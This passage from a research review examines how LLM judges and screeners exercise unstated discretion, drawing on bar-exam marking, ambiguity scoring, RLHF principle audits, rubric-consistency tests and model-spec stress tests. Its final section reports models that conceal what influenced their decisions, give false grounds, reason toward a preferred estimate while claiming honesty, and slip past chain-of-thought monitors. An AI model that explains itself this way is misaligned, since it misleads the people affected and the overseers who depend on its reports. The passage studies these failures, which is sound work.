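|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Omits the decisive section, so minimal credit |
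| Examiner B | 7 | Supports the conclusion, with the section implicit |
| Examiner C | 8 | Acceptable |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | Acceptable, but the section is missing |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Acceptable, with good-faith reasoning present |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Sound, but the section is missing |

Examiners A and B and all three models noticed the same omission but disagreed about its consequence, because a marker can treat a missing section as making the reasoning unusable or as a flaw in otherwise decent reasoning. The regulation doesn't specify which, so each marker had to assume one or the other.

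Noise is unlikely to explain the differences. The researchers reran the three models three times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make output repeatable. Claude's marks did not change, and the other two models' marks varied by less than half a point on average. The examiners did not mark the answers again, but A also gave 1 and 2 to two other answers that B and C marked between 6 and 7.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat both examiners' readings as legitimate, but error is harder to rule out. The regulation also requires markers to assess each issue in a question separately, and the official answer gives five points to each part. A's recorded comment criticises only the reasoning on the first part. Even if that reasoning deserved no marks, a correct and reasonably argued second part should have earned more than one. A's strict view of the omission may well be permissible, but it doesn't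 fully explain the total.

### Agreement between models as evidence

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for more than two markers and for the size of the gaps between their marks. Alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for the three models in the table. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. So the examiners were about as consistent as the models, except where the regulation left the band undecided.

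The higher figure does not show that the models are better markers. Alpha for the models was still 0.57 when the researchers removed the regulation from the prompt, and 0.47 without the official answer. Some of the agreement must therefore come from something other than the rules, such as similar training or common marking habits, so the models' agreement on a disputed answer is poor evidence that the regulation settles it.

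All 26 models marked the three disputed answers. Twenty-two models gave an average mark of at least 5, three averaged between 3 and 5, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33. None consistently marked as low as A, who gave 1 or 2. Even GPT-5.4 Nano, which was as strict as A on two of the answers, gave 5.5 to the one about the unpublished change of directors described above. Legal skill made no obvious difference to the marking. When the models sat the exam themselves, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but they gave the disputed answers average marks of 6.0 and 6.5.

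Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models converged on the majority reading, shared by B and C. That conclusion depends partly on the cutoff they chose. B and C gave marks from 6 to 8, and only 16 of the 26 models had averages in that range. On the answer in the table, the three models chose "acceptable", a middle band that none of the examiners' marks fell into. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three models in the middle group, gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5, so its average reflects a crude use of the scale more than a considered judgment. It is safer to conclude that almost none of the models treated the omission as severely as A did. Three examiners and three disputed answers are also too few to show how common A's view is among Thai examiners.

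The usual way of choosing an LLM judge would make this worse. A developer who picks the model that best matches the examiners' average will tend to reject any model that marks like A, because B and C outweigh A in the average. The chosen model will agree well with the panel, but candidates will never be marked by an examiner who, like A, insists on the section number. This would change the marking policy without a decision by the Bar Council, even if some would call the change an improvement.

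### DELTA: scoring a text by the disagreement it produces

The comparisons so far began with existing disputes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, October 2026) presents DELTA, a measure meant to help organisations find disputes before they delegate any decisions. DELTA scores a rule by how much readers disagree when they apply it to particular cases. The paper uses "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well. Other researchers have used similar methods on the rules that developers write for their own models.

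The automated version starts with several alternative wordings of a rule. GPT-5 receives two of them and writes short scenarios that comply with the first and violate the second. For example, if one version of our job posting required three calendar years and another required three full-time equivalent years, GPT-5 could describe the applicant with one year full-time and three half-time, who has four calendar years but only 2.5 full-time equivalent. Such cases are likely to expose disagreement over a third version that requires "three years" without saying how to count them.

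GPT-5 also invents 30 people with a stake in the subject, in pairs with opposing interests, and describes each one's concerns in a few sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers as each person, judging in separate queries whether the rule permits each case and whether the rule prohibits it. The combined judgment x is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 if both questions get the same answer. For example, a rule against using AI for homework neither clearly permits nor prohibits a student from using AI to quiz herself, so a reader might answer no to both questions.

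If x̄ is the average judgment across all readers, the disagreement on a case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

and the DELTA score is the average of d across all cases. If all 30 readers think the rule permits a case, d is 0. If 24 think it does and 6 think it prohibits the case, x̄ is 0.8 and d is 0.64. An even split gives the maximum of 1.

The score is also 1 if every reader gives 0.5, although they all agree that the rule doesn't settle the case. The researchers can separate the two situations by splitting d into uncertainty within each reader and differences between readers. Whoever revises the rule can then see whether it probably needs a new clause or only a definition.

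### How well DELTA works

Dong and colleagues compared the simulated readers with human readers on 20 university speech policies, which ranged from a precise ban on inciting imminent lawless action to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Thirty American adults, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The human and simulated scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. The researchers chose the controversies themselves, so the comparison did not test the automatic generation of cases.

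When GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated each policy's ambiguity directly from 1 to 7, their average ratings tracked human disagreement less well than DELTA did. A longer prompt that told the models to imagine concrete cases and diverse readers also did poorly. Direct ratings probably depend too much on how definite the wording sounds. For example, a rule that new commercial buildings must be "net-zero" on completion sounds exact, but a developer and an environmentalist could disagree about whether buying carbon offsets is enough.

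For a further test, the researchers used this difference to write 20 statements about choosing an Australian head of state. Ten sounded vague but produced agreement, and ten sounded precise but produced disagreement. DELTA ranked the ten that produced agreement as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings put the statements in nearly the reverse order. Because the researchers designed the statements and the simulated readers to produce this pattern, the test shows that direct ratings can fail badly but gives little evidence of how often DELTA would succeed on ordinary rules.

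The scores are comparable only between rules tested on the same cases with the same readers. They also depend on how one model plays its assigned roles. Dong and colleagues turned off Gemini's reasoning partly because reasoning tends to reduce the spread of answers, so turning it on could make the same rule look clearer. A high score may also reflect the model's stereotypes about how a student activist or a university administrator would answer.

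A low score is the greater risk for an employer because all 30 simulated readers come from the same model and may share an unstated assumption. If Gemini counts calendar time under every persona, every simulated reader will pass the applicant with three half-time years, and the posting will look clear. Using models from several companies would help only if they read the requirement differently. In the Thai exam, 26 models from many developers did not consistently reproduce a reading held by one of just three examiners.

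## Statistical audits of principles and rubrics

In DELTA, simulated readers apply a rule to invented cases. An organisation that has been delegating for some time has thousands of real verdicts on file, and researchers can use these to estimate how far the written principles determined them. They work out which verdict the principles favour in each case, then compare it with the one on record.

The largest public records are alignment data, in which a human or model annotator has picked the better of two answers. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the annotator's latitude in this choice "alignment discretion". Razeghi drew on their audit.

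### Consensus, conflict and indifference

A principle can favour the first answer, the second or neither. For any list of principles and any pair of answers, there are then three possibilities:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours one answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Consensus works like the strict Pareto rule, with principles instead of criteria. So a consensus settles the case, while conflict or indifference leaves it open unless someone has supplied a further rule.

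Buyl and colleagues illustrate consensus and conflict with three principles: be helpful, avoid harm and refer to experts. The answer "911" is better than "You should call the emergency telephone number" by consensus. The principles conflict over "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor", because the first is more helpful and the second refers the user to an expert.

Their first measure, discretion arbitrariness, concerns the settled cases:

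arbitrariness = (consensus pairs where the annotator chose the other answer) ÷ (consensus pairs where the annotator chose either answer)

Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs. The three principles agree on 60 of them, and the annotator goes against that consensus on 12. Arbitrariness is 12/60, or 20%.

Principle supremacy concerns conflicts between two particular principles, c and c′:

supremacy of c over c′ = (conflicts where the annotator sided with c) ÷ (conflicts where the annotator sided with either)

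If "refer to experts" and "be helpful" conflict in ten pairs and the annotator sides with the experts in seven, the supremacy of "refer to experts" is 0.7. The researchers combine these figures into one priority weight w for each principle, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. The predicted chance that the annotator sides with c over c′ when they conflict is 1/(1 + e^−(w_c − w_c′)). If the weight of c is higher by 1, that chance is about 73%.

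Discretion discrepancy compares the resulting rankings of two annotators:

discrepancy = (pairs of principles that the two rank in opposite order) ÷ (all pairs of principles)

If a person ranks avoiding harm first, experts second and helpfulness third, and a model swaps the last two, their rankings differ on one of the three pairs of principles, a discrepancy of 33%. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

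### Two data sets and 21 principles

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and 16,422 pairs from another safety data set, PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither data set came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers used 21 from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured.

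The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed on an answer or all favoured neither. Each principle taken alone favoured neither answer in more than half the pairs. Redrafting the list would not easily remove the cases the principles leave undecided. Adding principles would leave fewer pairs in which none favours an answer, but would probably create more conflicts. Narrower principles would conflict less but apply to fewer pairs.

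The table gives the main results. Developers train a reward model to predict human labels, then use it to train a chatbot. Discrepancy is measured against the human annotators' general preference.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model (Llama 3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
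| Chatbot trained with a reward model (Llama 3 8B) | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for the human annotators' choices. They never saw the 21 principles, and Anthropic has said that it largely let its annotators rely on their own intuitions about harm. An annotator who went against a consensus may have been applying a sensible principle that isn't on the list. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither option. It seems safer to treat the 28.9% as the share of apparently settled cases in which this list predicts a different label from the one the annotator chose.

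Some of that share is probably carelessness. The Llama reward model learned from the same people's labels, but its preferences went against the consensus less often than theirs did, as we would expect if training had averaged out some of their careless mistakes.

The PKU data provide a baseline for judging the discrepancy figures, because annotators also recorded which answer was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking of principles implied by their helpfulness labels differs from the one implied by their general preference by 25.6%, and the ranking implied by their safety labels differs by 32.1%. The rankings for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 are all at least that close to the general-preference ranking. Buyl and colleagues conclude that these models reflect human discretion poorly, which seems too strong for this data set. The conclusion fits HH-RLHF better, where DeepSeek-V3's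 ranking was about as far from the human one as a random ranking would be.

They also suggest that training a chatbot with a reward model may fail to pass on human priorities. The Llama chatbot's discrepancy on HH-RLHF was 69.0% before this training and 71.2% after it, although its reward model's discrepancy was only 14.3%. But the researchers measured the chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two answers was better, whereas the training rewards the answers it writes, so it could have learned to write according to human priorities without learning to judge by them.

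### When a model decides what each principle favours

The measurement of GPT-4o's arbitrariness at under 1% is partly circular, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o decided what each principle favoured, and the researchers then checked whether its overall choices agreed with those decisions. The low figure shows that GPT-4o is consistent with its own readings of the principles, but not that those readings are right.

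The same problem affects every other row of the table. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet opposes a consensus, it may be departing from the principles, or it may read one of them differently from GPT-4o. One pair of answers comes from a conversation with a user who thinks companies should not hire mentally ill people. The first answer asks whether a person should be "reliable" in a job. The second calls it "a really bad idea" to hire people with untreated mental health problems for certain jobs. One of the 21 principles is that an AI should never provide information unless it is very confident the information is valid. GPT-4o found that this principle favoured the second answer. Many people would find the opposite, because the second answer makes a sweeping claim without evidence.

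The researchers showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders and dropped the cases where the order affected its judgment, which were 0.7% of one data set and 3% of the other. This removes judgments that change with the order, but not consistent judgments that other people would dispute. Repeating the audit with Claude as the assessor would be more informative. Claude's arbitrariness would presumably fall and GPT-4o's would rise, and the size of the change would indicate how much these results depend on who interprets the principles.

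### Schematic adherence

An auditor can do without an outside assessor by comparing a judge's overall verdict with the judge's own scores on each criterion. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The judge first compared each pair of chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

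The researchers fitted a regression like the ones in the hiring studies:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, each f is the judge's score on one criterion, each β is the weight that criterion seems to carry, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, so that a criterion can matter more in combination with another. Schematic adherence is the higher R² of the two versions, where

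R² = 1 − (sum of (o − ô)²) ÷ (sum of (o − ō)²)

with ô the verdict the equation predicts and ō the average verdict. As a small example, take four pairs of answers and a rubric with one criterion. A judge finds the first two pairs weak on it and gives overall verdicts of 1 and 3, then finds the other two strong and gives 3 and 5. The equation predicts 2 for the weak pairs and 4 for the strong ones, so it misses by 1 each time, and the squared misses add up to 4. The squared distances from the average verdict of 3 add up to 8. R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, so the judge's own scores explain half the variation in its verdicts.

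| Judge | Schematic adherence (R²) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasons | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasons | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasons | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasons | 0.10–0.13 | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues take the low R² values as evidence that judges depart from their own rubric. All four models are now old and, more fundamentally, R² can be low for several reasons.

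Some of the unexplained variance is discretion authorised in the prompt, which included an instruction to think about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that followed this instruction would give correctness more weight for a maths question and style more weight for a poem, so no single set of weights could reproduce its verdicts.

Failures to extract a score from a model's output also lower the share of variance explained. Depending on the setting, the researchers could not extract a score from about 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments, and they recorded these as "no preference". These failures must account for some of that model's very low figures. They can't account for most of QwQ-32B's unexplained variance, which was half or more of the total, because extraction failed for at most about 5% of its judgments.

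A high R² is not reassuring either. If a judge gave style 90% of the weight in every case, its scores would explain its verdicts almost perfectly, even though the rubric's author might strongly object to that weighting. The equation for Gemini 2.0 Flash's hiring scores also fitted well, although every weight in it came from the model. Schematic adherence measures whether a judge combines its scores consistently, so it does not detect latent discretion when the judge applies a fixed, unstated trade-off rule.

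The judges' scores on most of the criteria were also correlated above 0.93, so a judge that preferred an answer's style nearly always preferred its completeness too. The better answers may have been better on every criterion, or the judge may have formed a general impression and based all five scores on it. In the second case, a verdict can closely match the criterion scores even if the criteria had little influence on it.

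Averaging verdicts hides all of this. When the researchers fitted the equation to the benchmark's final chatbot rankings instead of single verdicts, it explained 99.8% of the variation. The ranking may be all that someone choosing a chatbot needs, but a job applicant gets a single verdict, so the unexplained part isn't averaged away.

### Separating noise from judgment

Noise also lowers R². *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when judges gave one verdict per question at a setting that lets output vary, an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed on a repeat run. For 28% of the questions, verdicts changed so often that a stable result would take 15 or more runs.

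An auditor could estimate how much of the variance the rubric consistently leaves unexplained by running the judge several times on the same cases. Suppose the criterion scores explain 55% of the variance in verdicts and the repeat runs show that another 15% is noise. The remaining 30% recurs from run to run and needs some other explanation, such as weights that vary by task or a consideration outside the rubric. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measured noise with five repeat runs, as one input to a method for limiting how far biases can move a judge's scores.

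Repeat runs with a fixed prompt don't show how much a verdict depends on the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that an organisation settles on one wording of its scoring instruction, so any quirks that wording produces carry over into its verdicts. Measuring them would require paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the criteria and cases the same.

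In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges. When the judges marked answers as right or wrong, more detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models lowered it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much, so an employer who checked only accuracy could adopt a much stricter screener without noticing.

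### Reversing the number scale

Changing the scale is an especially clean test because it can leave a rubric's meaning unchanged. If 5 means excellent on a five-point scale, an auditor can relabel the levels so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should then give 1 to an answer that previously earned 5. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran this test on seven judges and five benchmarks.

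They converted each reversed score s back to the normal scale as 6 − s and counted how often it matched the original. Because a judge may also disagree with itself when nothing has changed, they ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

deficit = (agreement between two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal and a reversed run)

The table gives the results for four of the judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries:

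| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Gemma almost always gives the same judgment when the scale stays the same, so nearly all its changes came with the reversal, while most of GPT-5.4's disagreement was ordinary noise. The two look equally robust in the middle column despite this difference. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark and exceeded 2 percentage points in 30. In 25 of those 30, the confidence interval was entirely above zero.

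This scale-direction bias is an error by the definitions used so far, because the rubric defines each number and leaves nothing to interpret. The bias persists across repeat runs, so it is not noise. An auditor who subtracted the noise from a judge's unexplained variance and called the rest discretion could therefore be counting such errors as discretion.

The size of the bias may depend on how much the criterion leaves to judgment. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which is assessed by checking a summary's claims against the source, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge with nothing external to check against has to construct its own standard and is more easily swayed by the numbers. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and their results on another benchmark count against it, since safety was among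 the most affected qualities there even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

A judge might also misunderstand a reversed scale because it is unusual. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched 87% of the time across two reversed runs, so they weren't random, but the model could have repeated the same mistake. The test shows that the direction of the scale affects scores, but not that the familiar direction gives the wrong ones.

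Averaging a normal and a reversed score brought the judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. Much of that gain probably came from having two scores instead of one. Kim and colleagues compared this mixed average with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores, and it did not clearly beat both in any of 20 settings.

### Stress-testing a developer's specification

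A model specification is a developer's description of how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps in such documents by finding requests on which models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had three models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats.

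Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger as their measure of disagreement. If six models score 2 and six score 5 on one value, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was their threshold for high disagreement. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 divided most of the models.

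These counts don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to be divisive. Disagreement across all twelve models is also weak evidence of a gap in any one document, since the four developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at five OpenAI models, which share a published specification. Three models served as evaluators and voted on whether each answer complied with it: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was itself one of the five. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind, counting an answer as flagged if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous:

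| Outcome for the five answers | Random scenarios | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most for the argument because when five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. All five failed 4.6 times as often where the models disagreed. Within the high-disagreement group, the rate rose from 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7% of those with the most. The researchers read the flagged scenarios and found contradictions in the specification. For example, it tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving out risky information, so for some requests a model violates the specification whether it answers or refuses.

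Disagreement seems to point to problems in the text, but contradictions explain only a small part of it. In about 95% of the high-disagreement scenarios, at least one of the five answers passed. The 17.9% in which every answer passed are closer to this report's open cases, because substantially different answers all met the specification. For example, when asked for help building self-defence tools, all the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Nothing in the specification favoured either response.

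The evaluators are again the weak point. Each pair agreed on only 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers while o3 flagged 36%. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer supplied one. o3 passed it because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because it judged that omitting well-established theories breached the factual accuracy requirement. The result for the most divisive scenarios depends heavily on how the researchers combine the evaluators' votes. If one evaluator's objection is enough to flag an answer, all five answers fail in 49.4% of these scenarios instead of 9.7%.

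Zhang and colleagues treat the evaluators' disputes as useful because each one identifies a phrase that two careful readers interpret differently. A drafter could work through these phrases and decide, for instance, whether accuracy forbids omissions. Searching for disagreement will still miss some gaps. For example, the specification tells the five OpenAI models to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, but also to be factually accurate. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so comparing their answers would not reveal the tension between the two instructions.

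## Whether models disclose the judgment they added

Statistical audits need hundreds of verdicts, or answers from several models, but an applicant or recruiter who wants to understand one decision usually has only the explanation that came with it. Models don't reliably state the premises they add, so reading explanations is not enough to find latent discretion. In most experiments, models often leave out what influenced a decision, and sometimes they cite something that didn't.

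### Three failures of disclosure

Suppose a model rejects our applicant with two years of full-time work and two of half-time work. The explanation could be "does not meet the three-year requirement", which omits the model's choice to count only full-time work. It could give a false reason, such as missing employment dates, when the dates are in the file or adding them would not change the decision. Or it could present a contestable reading as the stated criterion, as in "the posting requires three years of full-time work", when the posting doesn't mention full-time work.

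When GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in TradeoffBench without stating a premise, that was an omission. ChatGPT's rationale that digitising flap books promoted "inclusivity" is closer to a contestable reading. A reader who has the criteria can catch a contestable reading because the premise is stated. To detect an omission, researchers have to change the case and see how the model's answer responds, because the premise is missing from the text.

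### How researchers test for them

A researcher can detect omissions by changing one factor, as in the triage experiments, and checking both whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful when it mentions the factor if and only if the decision changed, so citing a factor that made no difference is also unfaithful.

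*Position* (2026) describes testing for a false ground by changing whichever factor was presented as decisive in the model's reasoning. If the stated reason for rejecting an applicant was the lack of a degree, the researcher adds a degree and asks again. An unchanged decision doesn't prove the ground was false, since the applicant may have had a second shortcoming that was enough for rejection on its own.

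When a criterion such as "three years" can be read in more than one way, an auditor could substitute each permitted reading, see which ones reproduce the original decision, and check whether the explanation acknowledged the others. Someone has to decide which readings are permitted, which may be why there is much less evidence on failures to acknowledge other readings.

### Hiring, loan and admissions decisions

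*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for omissions. For each task, OpenAI's o3 reads 30 sample files and guesses which attributes might affect the decision. A second model writes two versions of each file, one that strengthens the attribute and one that weakens or removes it, and the model under test makes a decision on each. The search reports an attribute if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

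The researchers tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table gives the main attributes that raised acceptance rates without the models usually mentioning them:

| Task | Attribute | Models affected | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name or pronouns | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
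| Hiring | Name or affiliation suggesting a Black applicant | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Ability in Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity or religion | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

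Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it gave explanations that would each satisfy a reader who saw only that one. It rejected one application, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

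A lender should not consider religion, so that shift is an error. The preference for Spanish is closer to latent discretion, because the job description didn't mention languages and some employers would value them. However, a follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models, but the researchers count a dismissal such as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting" as a mention. If the factor influenced the decision anyway, dismissing it misleads the reader more than leaving it out would.

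Training a model to reason before answering did not obviously improve disclosure. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unmentioned factors in its loan decisions as a related model without that training.

### Reasoning models told to focus on the criteria

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The models rated essays, creative writing, CVs and patients from 1 to 10. The researchers then added details that should not count, such as a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde, or that the grader's boss had written the essay. Where a detail significantly shifted the ratings, a monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced them. The monitor knew which detail to look for, which a recruiter wouldn't.

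| Task | Influence detected, no extra instruction | Influence detected, told to focus on substance |
|---|---|---|
| Essay grading | 83% | 69% |
| Creative writing | 54% | 14% |
| Hiring | 46% | 9% |
| Medical triage | 42% | 5% |

Employers would naturally add an instruction like this, but it seems to keep such details out of the explanation more than out of the decision. Some of the fall could come from selection, because the percentages cover only details that still shifted the ratings. If the instruction helped models discount the details they had noticed, the remaining shifts would come from details they hadn't noticed. But selection can't explain the result of a separate test on everyday choices such as booking a flight, where a similar instruction barely reduced how often the detail changed the choice, yet detection fell from 16% to 5%.

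Often the model mentioned the detail in its reasoning and dismissed it, but its rating changed anyway. This monitor tended to count such cases as undetected, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues would count them as mentions, so disclosure rates from different studies are hard to compare.

### Influences that reach the reasoning but not the answer

People affected by a decision may see only the final answer, which discloses less than the reasoning behind it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on multiple-choice questions containing planted hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). In earlier tests, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

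*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined whether hints appeared in a model's reasoning and in its answer, using 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The hint appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. These figures come from keyword searches, so they probably count some cases where the model repeated a hint in its reasoning without saying it had followed it.

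LLM judges can also fail to disclose what influenced their choices. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of texts and asked six older models to choose the better one. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when it was labeled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950 than when the dates were swapped. It never mentioned the dates in its explanations.

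Newer systems that grade through coding tools can also add judgment without disclosing it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from several. Both tools gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models, and their reports to the user mostly gave no sign of this. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

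### False grounds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moral dilemma in which GPT-5.2 gave a false reason for its choice. A driverless car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again sparing the women. Chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

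A model can also state its premises but hide why it chose them. Betley and colleagues asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then lowered its assumed number of spots per giraffe step by step until the total was 36 million, while insisting that its estimates were honest. A reader could see each assumption, and none was absurd. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, given a version in which a high estimate helped the good cause, wrote that it should aim above the threshold. A screener could similarly try each way of counting half-time work until one gave the preferred result, then report only that one.

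Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether the reasons small models gave for rejecting a candidate affected their choices. The candidates were possible answers to questions about films and people, each with a short profile. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and compared the effect with that of an irrelevant sentence. In the first group of models, only the added fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7. A second group showed no significant difference. The stated reasons therefore seem to have mattered somewhat, at least for some models.

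Models probably make some decisions before they write the explanation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call an outside tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity and the choice changed, the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

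### Readings presented as the criterion

The evidence on contestable readings comes from tasks other than screening. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested AI research agents on vague requests and warns that they may give a well-cited answer to a broader or different question than the user intended, usually without signalling that information was missing. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude's reasoning replaced the standard in its instructions with a safety evaluation. The reasoning looked responsible, so only a reader who also had the instructions could have noticed the change.

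A model's undisclosed interpretation of a question can also be innocent. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, and mentioned a company the user might invest in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was OpenAI. In a forum discussion of *Value Leakage*, the researchers accept that models often interpreted the question as partly about the named company. That interpretation explains the whole difference for Gemini, but not for the Claude models.

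### Noise, and how people explain themselves

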